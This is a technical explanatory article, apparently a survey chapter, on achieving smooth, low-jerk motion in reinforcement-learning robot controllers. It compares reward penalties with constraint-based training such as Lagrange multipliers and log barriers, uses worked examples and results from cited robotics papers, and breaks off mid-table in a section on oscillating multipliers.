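# Smoothness and low jerk in robot control: constraints or reward penalties

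## Smooth motion and the two ways to ask a robot for it

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Engineers have used it to make four-legged robots walk, robot arms pick up objects and small drones fly. The score usually measures how well the robot does its task, such as how closely a walking robot keeps to the speed its operator commands. Engineers nearly always want the robot to move smoothly as well, without shaking its joints or switching its motors abruptly between extremes.

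The common way to ask for smooth motion is to subtract a penalty for rough motion, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the task score. The alternative is to set a limit, such as a maximum joint acceleration, and train for the best task score within it. A third group of methods changes the controller itself so that its output cannot jump. Which approach works best is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one about real robots.

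### Policies, rewards and simulation

The trained controller, called the policy, maps what the robot senses (joint angles, body orientation, sometimes a camera image) to an action. The action is often a less direct command than a motor torque. On legged robots, the policy typically sets target joint angles about 50 times a second, and a simple feedback loop running at 500 Hz or more converts the gap between target and actual angles into torque (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026, *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*). Smooth actions and smooth motion are therefore related but distinct.

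After every step the robot receives a reward. The part of it that measures the main goal is the task reward. Training does not maximise the reward of a single step; it maximises the expected return, a sum over the whole run in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) uses 0.99 for one set of simulated tasks. With that value, a reward 100 steps ahead (two seconds at 50 steps a second) counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

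Trial and error can break hardware, so engineers usually train a policy in a physics simulation and then copy it to the robot. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of action on a picking task. They ran 1,024 simulated copies of a Franka Emika Panda arm in parallel and varied the lighting, the camera position and the joints' stiffness and damping, so that the policy would not depend on one exact setup. In simulation, all four succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. On the physical arm, two succeeded 100% of the time, one succeeded about 42% of the time, and one never lifted the block. Good results in simulation are weak evidence of good results on hardware, and jerky motion is one reason for the gap.

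### What jerky motion does to a machine

In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues measured the extra current that jerky control draws on a real quadrotor drone. The best controller from an earlier project, Neuroflight, drew 22.87 amperes on average, even though its designers had heavily engineered its rewards for smoothness. Policies trained with the team's own method, which directly discourages abrupt changes in the policy's output, drew 4.86 amperes, and a conventional controller tuned by a standard recipe drew 8.07. Most Neuroflight policies were not fit to fly, and the oscillation could overheat the motors.

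The smoother policies used less current but followed the pilot's commands less accurately, missing the commanded rotation rate by 9.28 degrees per second on average, against 5.19 for Neuroflight. The comparison is also between ten new policies and one hand-picked older policy with a different reward, so the drop in current doesn't measure the effect of smoothness alone. Still, current fell by a factor of more than four, which is hard to attribute to anything else.

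Other robots have similar problems. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, call smooth policy output crucial for preventing motor vibration on legged robots. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) reports that, on a three-fingered robot, policies from simulation tended to output oscillating actions, which transferred badly and increased wear. In *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), a driving policy that flipped its throttle and steering between extremes did well in simulation but poorly on the real vehicle. In *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025), a policy that commanded torques directly vibrated too much for use on hardware until a much faster feedback loop filled in the commands between its outputs.

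*Tune to Learn* (2026) offers a hypothesis for why a harmless wobble in simulation can become a serious one on the robot. In this account, the policy reacts to sensor noise, or to some effect the simulator leaves out, with a small command. If the joint controller below it is stiff, it turns that command into a large torque. The torque pushes the robot further from the states seen in training, the policy reacts to those unfamiliar states, and the error grows into an oscillation. The experiments fit this account, since high-frequency oscillation became less common when the policy issued commands less often, which gave the joints time to settle between them.

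Rough motion can also come from badly chosen gains (the numbers that set how strongly a joint responds to an error) rather than from the policy. Azimi and colleagues found that such gains could cause vibration and trigger the arm's safety shutdown, so they lowered the stiffness.

### Why task reward alone tends to produce it

The simplest reason is that nothing in the standard formulation of reinforcement learning mentions smoothness. If two policies reach the goal equally well and one of them rattles, their returns are equal. The picking task of Azimi and colleagues illustrates this. The two kinds of action that succeeded every time on the real arm had median jerks of 16.03 and 52.59 m/s³, a threefold difference that the success rate does not register. (Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes; the formula comes below.)

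That would explain indifference to smoothness. Often, though, the task reward actively favours rough control, and optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing inputs over time, explains why. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, consider a system whose state $s$ responds linearly to a bounded action $a$:

$$\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)\,a, \qquad -1 \le a \le 1,$$

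where the aim is to maximise the accumulated value of $r(s) - c(a)$, a reward for the state minus a cost for the action. By a classical theorem, Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best action at each moment maximises

$$-c(a) + p^{\top} g(s)\,a,$$

where $p$ stands for how much a small change in the state is worth. Suppose the action costs nothing. The expression is then a straight line in $a$, and a straight line over an interval has its highest point at one end. The best action is full force one way or full force the other, depending on the sign of $p^{\top}g(s)$, and it flips whenever the sign does. Engineers know this pattern as bang-bang control. A cost proportional to $|a|$ adds a third option, zero, and leaves the jumps. A cost proportional to $a^2$ turns the line into a curve with a peak, at $a = p^{\top}g(s)/2$ when that value lies within the bounds, so the best action can vary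 gradually with the state.

Seyde and colleagues tested how far this applies to learning. They replaced the usual policy, which can choose any value in the range, with one restricted to the minimum or maximum of each action. On most of the simulated benchmark tasks, and with four different training algorithms, the restricted policy did about as well as the ordinary one. The ordinary policies had also learned to use mostly extreme values. On a task of swinging up a pole and balancing it, where the reward did include an action penalty, the ordinary policy pushed at full force during the swing and then used near-zero actions to hold the pole upright.

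The theory does not explain all rough control, which also appears where it is clearly not optimal. Mysore and colleagues built a toy problem, without inertia or noise, in which a single number has to follow a target. The policy observes the gap between the two, and its action is added to the number, so the ideal action equals the gap. The trained policies nevertheless acted almost like a two-valued switch and oscillated around the target. Mysore and colleagues suspect that policies learn to oscillate early in training and that later training fails to correct this.

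Xie and colleagues point to exploration, the random noise that training adds to actions to discover better ones. The noise is jittery, and because some of the jitter happens to score well, training fits the policy to it. The policy then responds too strongly to small changes in its input, which the sensors on a real robot produce constantly.

A fast control rate makes abrupt switching worse. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that, for another pole-balancing machine, short time steps make the simulation more accurate but also let a bang-bang policy switch at an artificially high frequency. A low-pass filter, which removes rapid variation from the policy's output, was critical for protecting the laboratory equipment.

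### Velocity, acceleration, jerk and action rate

A digital controller sees positions only at separate moments, so in practice each smoothness measure is a difference between neighbouring samples. Write $q_t$ for a joint's position at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $\Delta t$ for the time between steps. To keep the letters apart, acceleration is $\alpha_t$:

$$v_t = \frac{q_t - q_{t-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{v_t - v_{t-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad j_t = \frac{\alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1}}{\Delta t}.$$

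Velocity, acceleration and jerk are the first, second and third time derivatives of position. The action rate is the change in the command, $a_t - a_{t-1}$, which some papers divide by $\Delta t$.

Take a joint under control at 50 Hz, so that $\Delta t$ is 0.02 seconds, and let it turn through 0.12 radians, about seven degrees:

| Time (s) | Position (rad) | Velocity (rad/s) | Acceleration (rad/s²) | Jerk (rad/s³) |
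|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | | | |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | | |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 50 | |
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 2.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.5 | −50 | −5,000 |

The joint speeds up steadily and then brakes. Its acceleration never exceeds 50 rad/s² in size, so the whole movement satisfies a limit of 50. The jerk, however, jumps from zero to 5,000 rad/s³ in one step. This is the largest jerk the acceleration limit allows, because jerk cannot exceed $2A/\Delta t$ when acceleration stays within $\pm A$. A limit on acceleration therefore also limits jerk, but only loosely, and the bound gets looser as the control rate rises.

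Jerk is hard to compute accurately from measurements because the calculation divides by $\Delta t$ three times. In this example, an error of a thousandth of a radian in a single position reading can produce a false jerk of up to 375 rad/s³. Much of the work on legged robots penalizes or limits joint acceleration and action rate rather than jerk. Xie and colleagues describe penalizing the action rate as the prevailing approach for four-legged and humanoid robots.

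Papers use the terms "jerk" and "acceleration" loosely. Freitag and colleagues include a "jerk" penalty in their robot-arm tasks, but its formula is the size of $v_t - v_{t-1}$, the change in joint velocity, which is acceleration multiplied by the step length. In the table above, this penalty would equal 1 rad/s at each of the last three steps, the same during the steady speeding-up as at the sudden reversal. For another set of tasks, they describe an acceleration penalty, but its formula adds up the sizes of the actions. Azimi and colleagues, by contrast, compute jerk as the change in acceleration divided by the time step.

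"Action rate" has a different problem, because its physical meaning depends on what the action commands. Once divided by $\Delta t$, the action rate is a commanded velocity if the action is a target position, and a commanded acceleration if the action is a target velocity. If the action is a torque, the action rate is closer to jerk, because acceleration follows torque. A lower action rate in two papers can therefore mean that different physical quantities were smoothed.

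### A weight or a limit

Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$, meaning whichever measure of rough motion the engineer has chosen. The penalty formulation folds it into the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \,(r_t - w\,c_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the task reward and $w$ the weight. The weight sets how much task reward a unit of roughness is worth, so it is expressed in units of reward. Engineers generally find a good value by training the policy, watching the robot and trying again. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the policy may do very little if the weight is too large, and may ignore the penalty and keep oscillating if it is too small.

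The other formulation keeps the two quantities apart:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_t\Big] \le d.$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with a limit $d$, and a policy that satisfies every constraint is called feasible. The engineer sets $d$ instead of a weight, and the training algorithm must find a way to enforce it. Kim and colleagues argue that limits are easier to set because they have physical units. For example, a joint's speed limit can come straight from the robot's description file.

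A single controller can use constraints for some requirements and reward penalties for others. Kim and colleagues used ten constraints, covering joint positions, velocities and torques, unwanted body contacts and the gait pattern. They kept smoothness as one of the three remaining reward terms, penalizing the first and second differences of the joint targets. Freitag and colleagues argue for this kind of division because, in their view, motion smoothness has no natural threshold and engineers should trade it off continuously against the task.

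### Average limits and per-step limits

The CMDP limit applies to an expected sum, so individual steps can exceed the average it allows. Suppose an engineer wants joint acceleration to average no more than 10 rad/s². If a joint accelerates at 5 rad/s² for 99 steps and 500 rad/s² for one, the average is (99 × 5 + 500) / 100 = 9.95, and the movement passes. A per-step limit of 10 would reject it because of the one violent step, which is probably the step that damages the gearbox. The expectation also averages over many episodes, so several gentle episodes can offset a rough one.

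Kim and colleagues convert an average limit $D$ into a limit $d$ on the discounted sum by setting $d = D/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, an average limit of 10 becomes a limit of 1,000 on the discounted sum.

A penalty that is linear in acceleration has the same weakness as the average limit, because it is the same for the movement with the spike as for a constant 9.95 rad/s². A penalty on the square of acceleration is about 25 times as large for the movement with the spike as for the constant one. The shape of the cost function can matter as much as the choice between a weight and a limit, so comparisons between the two formulations are hard to interpret if they also change the cost function.

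Kim and colleagues approximate a per-step limit within the CMDP. They set the cost to 1 at any step where the quantity leaves its permitted range and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the probability of a violation. In the example above, with a permitted range up to 10 rad/s², that probability is 1 in 100. Limiting the average cost to zero would forbid violations, but they found this hard to satisfy when the policy and its surroundings are partly random, so they set the limit to a small positive value.

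Real hardware can have true per-step limits. Franka Robotics' *Robot and interface specifications* require the commanded position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of each joint to stay below stated maxima. Franka Robotics give a maximum jerk of 6,500 m/s³ for the Panda arm's hand in straight-line motion, more than a hundred times the median jerks that Azimi and colleagues measured while the same model of arm picked up blocks. The figures are not strictly comparable, since a median taken over 40-millisecond steps misses short peaks. Even so, the gap suggests that a manufacturer's limit can protect the machine and still permit motion that is clearly not smooth.

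### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Engineers call almost any addition to the task reward "reward shaping", but these additions serve two different purposes. Some are hints that speed up learning. A robot rewarded only for reaching its goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so the engineer adds a small reward for progress. With the right mathematical form, this hint leaves the best policy unchanged. Other additions are meant to change the behaviour the robot learns. A penalty on jerk or action rate is normally of this kind and, as Christmann and colleagues note, modifies the original objective.

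The navigation task in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* includes both a hint and a preference. A wheeled robot receives one reward for progress along a precomputed path, which is a hint, and another for keeping its accelerations small, which is a preference about how it should drive. If training were perfect and instantaneous, the engineer could delete the progress reward and lose nothing, but deleting the acceleration reward would change how the robot drives.

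## The case for setting limits

Engineers who argue for limits usually start by complaining about weights. The reward for a walking robot often has ten or more terms, each with its own weight, and Kim and colleagues report that finding a satisfactory set often takes several months. They propose turning most of those terms into constraints, and they make the most detailed case for doing so in their 2024 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*. The argument is that a limit, unlike a weight, has a physical unit and means something on its own, so an engineer can take it from a motor's specification, check it on the finished robot and carry it over to a different robot.

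### What a weight leaves open

Kim and colleagues' own reward illustrates the problem. It multiplies the squared error in the robot's speed by 10 and the squared change in its joint targets by 0.06. Suppose a robot with twelve joints moves every target by 0.1 radians (about six degrees) in one step, after moving them by the same amount in the previous step. The penalty is 0.06 × 12 × 0.1² = 0.0072. Missing the commanded speed by about 0.027 m/s would reduce the reward by the same amount.

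So the weight sets only the relative penalty on speed error and abrupt commands. How abrupt the commands end up depends on how much they help the robot track its speed, which varies with the robot and the ground. The relative penalty also changes with the control rate. At 200 steps a second instead of 100, the same motion moves each target half as far per step, so the squared change falls to a quarter while the speed error stays the same. A limit on the action rate in radians per second would need no adjustment.

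Some limits are already specified, like the maximum joint speeds in a robot's description file. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, limit joint torque to 3 newton-metres on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, because its actuators should not exceed that. They argue that engineers should not have to find such limits by trying values and retraining.

Smoothness limits are harder to find. Chane-Sane and colleagues limit joint acceleration to 800 rad/s² and action rate to 80 rad/s, but both limits are loose. At 800 rad/s², a joint goes from rest to the robot's speed limit of 16 rad/s in 20 milliseconds, which is one control step. An action rate of 80 rad/s lets a joint's target jump by 1.6 radians, or about 92 degrees, in the same step. Stating a limit in physical units does not guarantee a sensible value, but it lets readers calculate that the value is loose, which they could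 not tell from a penalty weight of 0.06.

### Eleven constraints on seven robots

Kim and colleagues trained controllers for seven simulated robots. Six had four legs, and the seventh, Atlas, had two. The robots weighed 11 to 135 kg and had legs 0.4 to 0.9 m long. Each controller had to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate while crossing hills, steps and stairs. It had no camera and relied on readings from the robot's joints and body.

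Training had two stages. First, a teacher policy learned by reinforcement learning, using information that only a simulator can supply, such as ground friction and the shape of the terrain around each foot. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher from the readings a real robot has. The first stage used the rewards and constraints.

The reward consisted only of a command-tracking term, a smoothness penalty, and a penalty on squared joint torque. Ten constraints applied to the robot's motion, and an eleventh required the policy to treat the left and right sides of the body alike.

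| Constraint | Limit on the Raibo robot | What changed on other robots |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 2.5% of readings outside the range | Hip ranges for Atlas, which the team set by hand from online videos |
| Joint speed | 2.5% of readings outside the range | The range, automatically from the description file |
| Joint torque | 2.5% of readings outside the range | The range, automatically from the description file |
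| Contact by any part except the feet | 2.5% of steps | Nothing |
| Height and tilt of the body | 2.5% of steps outside the range | The range, to suit the robot's size |
| Gait pattern | 25% of foot readings out of time | The pattern, for a two-legged robot |
| Body motion nobody commanded | 0.35 on average | Nothing |
| Foot slip | 0.2 m/s on average | 0.5 m/s for Atlas |
| Foot clearance | At least 7 cm on average | 5 cm for the two smallest robots, 15 cm for Atlas |
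| Foot height | At most 11 cm on average | 9 cm for the two smallest robots, 20 cm for Atlas |
| Left-right symmetry of the policy | 0.1 | Nothing |

All seven policies met all their limits in simulation. The team changed only the torque weight between robots, leaving the other two reward weights fixed. They scaled it automatically by the robot's mass but still had to adjust it by hand. Before the mass scaling, the final values ranged from 0.001 on Atlas to 0.03 on the Mini-cheetah, a thirtyfold difference that supports the claim that weights transfer badly.

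The smoothness weight, however, was 0.06 on every robot and needed no retuning, although the heaviest robot weighed twelve times as much as the lightest. This is probably because the penalty acts on commanded joint angles, which cover a similar range whether a leg is 40 or 90 cm long, whereas torque grows steeply with size and mass. Kim and colleagues' paper therefore supports limits on contact, gait and foot motion, but it does not test a limit on smoothness. If anything, it favours the ordinary smoothness penalty, at least when limits handle the other requirements.

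Another experiment tested whether the reward weights and the constraint limits interfere with each other. Doubling the smoothness weight made the commands smoother, doubling the torque weight reduced torque, and the policy still satisfied every constraint in both cases. With the other requirements fixed as limits, an engineer could adjust smoothness without disrupting the gait or causing the feet to slip.

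### Checking a limit on the real robot

The team ran the controllers on two physical robots, Raibo and the Mini-cheetah. Raibo ran over grass at 2 m/s and climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees. The team also used about 25 minutes of Raibo's sensor data, recorded on a hiking route and a campus route, to compute how often its joints left their permitted ranges. An average joint spent about ten seconds outside its angle range (a violation rate of 0.007), three seconds outside its torque range (0.002) and a second or two outside its speed range (0.001). All three rates were well under the limit of 0.025.

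This kind of check is one of the main advantages of a limit, which gives the engineer a number to compare with the log. But the check covered only three of the eleven constraints, the ones that the robot's sensors measure directly. Foot clearance and slip are hard to measure on a hillside, although they are easy to read from a simulator. The rates also leave out the size of each violation, so a joint slightly outside its torque range counts the same as one far outside it.

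A limit on action rate is easy to verify because the controller can log its own commands. Limits on acceleration and jerk are harder to verify from noisy position readings.

### Moving the same settings to a heavier robot

To test whether limits transfer better than weights, Kim and colleagues built a second controller that used rewards alone. Of its twelve reward terms, one measured command tracking, five represented physical requirements (body contact, joint speed, joint acceleration, joint torque and action smoothness), and six shaped the walking style, for example by penalizing foot slip. The team tuned the weights until the controller worked well on Raibo, then applied both methods to Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. The only change they made was the automatic correction of the torque weight for mass.

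With the constraints, Anymal C tracked commands about as well as Raibo had, but with the twelve-term reward it tracked them poorly and its hip joints moved well away from their normal stance. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to the sizes of the reward terms, which changed with the robot's mass and build. The penalty for leaving the normal stance had kept Raibo's hips in place but was too small to have much effect on Anymal C.

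The result is plausible but narrow. Nobody retuned the twelve weights for Anymal C, so the experiment measures how badly untouched weights transfer and leaves open how well a reward-only controller could do after retuning. It also covers only one pair of robots.

On Raibo, the twelve-term reward tracked commands better than the constrained controller, with an average error of 0.359 against 0.498. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their quadratic tracking term, because the exponential term in the twelve-term reward responds more sharply to small errors. When they switched to the exponential form and chose new weights to suit it, their error fell to 0.367, close to the twelve-term result. When they trained this version for Anymal C with the same weights, the error was 0.547, about 50% higher than on Raibo, so using constraints did not remove the loss in accuracy from changing robots.

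A smaller demonstration in the paper's appendix shows where the savings come from. It starts with a simple robot controller trained on two rewards, one for moving forward at more than 1 m/s and one for low torque. The trained robot moves, but its shins hit the ground, its feet slip, and it doesn't trot. An engineer then fixes the three faults one at a time, first with penalties and then with limits. Each row below is a full training run.

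| Run | Setting the engineer changed | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties, 1 | Contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Penalties, 2 | Contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Penalties, 3 | Contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Penalties, 4 | Slip weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
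| Penalties, 5 | Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Penalties, 6 | Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Penalties, 7 | Slip weight 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Penalties, 8 | Gait weight 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Penalties, 9 | Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Limits, 1 | Contact limit 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| Limits, 2 | Slip limit 0.1 m/s | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
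| Limits, 3 | Gait limit 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

The requirements interact under both methods. With penalties, adding the gait term pushed slip from 0.09 back up to 0.12 m/s, and the speed reward fell from 0.92 to 0.87. With limits, adding the gait requirement also increased slip, from 0.05 to 0.09 m/s, but slip stayed under its limit of 0.1, so the engineer had nothing to fix. As requirements accumulate, not having to readjust earlier settings probably matters more than how easy any single number is to choose.

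The comparison of nine runs with three is less informative. The team chose the weights for the demonstration and changed them by factors of ten or a hundred, so an engineer with better first guesses might have needed five runs. The engineer also had to know in advance that 0.1 m/s of slip is acceptable.

### Tuning cost and accountability

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025, revised 2026) makes the same argument for deep learning in general. None of its experiments involves a robot or reinforcement learning. It restricts its claim to non-negotiable requirements and accepts that a penalty may suit a soft preference better. It proves that for some problems no fixed penalty weight yields the constrained optimum. Its other arguments concern accountability and the effort of tuning penalty weights.

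Advocates of limits mainly object to tuning a penalty weight because it sets a trade-off, so the engineer has to run the controller to find out how smooth the motion will be. The weight has no natural starting value, because the quantities it balances may have different units. Its effect is often nonlinear, so the result of one run is a poor guide to the next. A weight that works on one task may fail on another, and if there are several penalties, the engineer must choose all the weights together.

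They illustrate the work of tuning a penalty with a small network that classifies handwritten digits and should use at most half of its connections. They penalized active connections and searched for a penalty weight that would keep the share of active connections within one percentage point of 50%. Weights of 0.001 and 1 left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active. They then repeatedly tried a weight between the two that had come closest to 50% from above and below, which gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%. The search took seven training runs, while a method that enforces the limit directly can meet it in one.

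Whether the seven runs were necessary depends on what the engineer needs. If the requirement is to use no more than half of the connections, the second run met it, and the seventh, at 50.5%, slightly missed it. Engineers usually aim for the exact level because overshooting lowers performance, but here accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in every run. Overshooting may do more harm in a robot, since a policy that moves much more gently than necessary may also be slow. Each run also takes longer for a robot. Kim and colleagues needed about 24 hours to train one teacher policy on a single graphics card, so at that rate a seven-run search for one weight would take a week.

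In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that training raises while the model violates a limit and lowers while the model is within it. The task was to sort 400 points into two equal classes while giving the first class an average predicted probability of at least 70%, a requirement chosen to conflict with accuracy. They tried 20 fixed weights from 0 to 100, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, which set how fast the multiplier changes.

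The model reached the target average probability of 70% with 15 of the 20 step sizes, at an accuracy of about 84%. None of the 20 fixed weights brought it to 70%. The 14 smallest weights left the average probability at 54% or below, and the next, 2.15, raised it to 75% and reduced accuracy to 74%.

This is less decisive than it sounds. In the successful runs the multiplier settled at about 1.83, between two neighbouring weights in the sweep, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede in a footnote that a finer sweep may well find a weight that works, and a few more runs between those two values would probably have been enough. Their stronger argument is that the step size affects how quickly training reaches the target, so a wide range of values will work, whereas the weight determines where training ends up and so must fall within a narrow range. The multiplier also added little training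 time, about 5% in this experiment and under 2% in the one on digits.

Limits also make designers more accountable, regardless of how long tuning takes. A stated limit is a true or false claim about the finished model, so other people can check or dispute it, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement too, but it can pass for routine tuning. Whoever is responsible for a robot's gearboxes would question raising the acceleration limit from 300 to 500 rad/s², but probably not cutting a smoothness weight from 0.06 to 0.04.

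This is a good argument for writing the limit down but a weaker one for training with it, because a team can train with penalties and still refuse to release any policy whose logged acceleration exceeds 300 rad/s². Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that the level a penalized model reaches can be measured, but object that nobody has stated a level to compare it with. An acceptance test provides one, although a team that trains with penalties may need several attempts to pass it.

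### Limits need tuning too

One objection to limits is that someone still has to choose them. Kim and colleagues took the limits on foot slip and uncommanded body motion from logs recorded during training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, limit the energy use of a small humanoid because they find that energy weights have no clear physical meaning, but they use a stepwise search to find the limit. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, constrain smoothness itself and set their limits by measuring the motion of an existing policy. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a method for adjusting reward weights automatically from constraint thresholds, and calls the thresholds "intuitive hyperparameters". That seems right, since thresholds are easier to reason about than weights but still have to be chosen.

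Enforcing a limit also adds settings to tune. Kim and colleagues used a log barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as a quantity approaches its limit from inside. One setting controls how sharply the penalty rises near the limit. Making the rise ten times more gradual kept the policy far inside its limits but worsened its command tracking. When the rise was ten times sharper, uncommanded body motion ended at 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. A second setting controls how far training temporarily relaxes a limit that the policy cannot yet meet, and increasing it tenfold led to a similar violation. One pair of values worked for all seven robots, so a team may need to tune these settings only once.

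Chane-Sane and colleagues have a strictness setting for every constraint, and they have more than 60 constraints because they count each joint separately. When they enforced all of them at full strictness, the robot learned nothing. They ended up using full strictness for collisions and ground-contact forces and gradually increasing the strictness of the rest, including the smoothness limits.

Limits can reduce tuning work because an engineer can set some of them before training starts, while the only way to judge a weight is to train with it. Joint speed and torque ranges come from a file, and foot clearance comes from the size of the robot and the height of the obstacles. For requirements like these, limits probably remove most of the tuning work, and the savings grow with each new robot. Limits don't have the advantage in the number of settings, though. Kim and colleagues replaced twelve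 weights with three weights, eleven limits and two barrier settings, or sixteen numbers in all, and several of the limits also need a permitted range.

For smoothness, setting a limit instead of a weight mostly shifts the tuning work to choosing the limit. Manufacturers' limits on acceleration and jerk protect the machine, but judging by the figures for the Panda arm, a robot can respect them and still move roughly. Engineers usually find a tighter limit by training a policy, measuring it and judging it too rough, much as they would when tuning a weight. The resulting number is easier to check and to explain to colleagues than a weight. But Kim and colleagues used the same smoothness weight on seven very different robots, so it is unclear whether a smoothness limit would have saved them any tuning.

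## How training enforces a limit

Reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the policy to raise the expected return, and have no built-in way to reject a policy that exceeds a limit. To enforce a limit, an engineer has to change how training calculates the return so that policies within the limit get higher returns than those that exceed it.

A penalty's slope, meaning how much the penalty changes when the robot moves slightly more roughly, matters more here than its size. If all nearby policies incur the same large penalty, the penalty doesn't indicate which change to the policy would make the motion smoother. The methods below differ mainly in where the slope is steep and where it is flat.

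### Lagrange multipliers

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of task rewards under policy $\pi$, and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected discounted sum of costs, which should not exceed $d$. The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

The maximisation is ordinary training with a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier. The minimisation adjusts the weight after each round of training:

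$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price for violating the constraint. Suppose the limit on average joint acceleration is 10 rad/s², the policy averages 14 and $\eta$ is 0.05. The weight then rises by 0.2 per round. If the policy later averages 8, the weight falls by 0.1 per round.

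Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied this rule to neural-network policies for six simulated robots. They credit the idea to earlier work, including a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar. To prolong the life of the robots' motors, they limited the average torque to 25%. They compared the multiplier with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Each cell below gives the average torque, then the task reward.

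| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same fixed weight was too weak for the swimmer and so strong for the half-cheetah that it earned no reward. With the multiplier, three of the six robots finished within the limit and the other three slightly above it. But the multiplier clearly failed on the walker. The walker met the limit without any penalty, so the constraint should have barely reduced its reward, yet with the multiplier it earned less than a fifth as much. The fixed weights differed by factors of thousands, so the experiment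 is weak evidence of how a carefully tuned one would have performed.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the method ends at a feasible policy under certain conditions. One is that minimizing the constrained quantity alone would never get stuck above the limit. This is plausible for torque, because a policy that applies none is always feasible. It is less obvious for acceleration on a walking robot, which will fall over if it stops driving its joints. The weight must also change ever more slowly relative to the policy. In the robot experiments, the weight's step size started at 0.0000005 and shrank during training, to avoid oscillation.

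### Why the weight oscillates, and how to damp it

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the oscillation with control theory. The multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Integral controllers tend to overshoot because the accumulated total takes time to fall.

As a toy example, suppose each round of training raises a robot's average acceleration by 2 rad/s², because faster movement earns more task reward, and lowers it by 1 rad/s² for each unit of penalty weight. A weight of 2 would hold the acceleration steady. The limit is 10 rad/s², the acceleration starts at 12 rad/s², and the step size is 1.

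| Round | Acceleration, standard rule | Weight | Acceleration, damped rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 3.5 |
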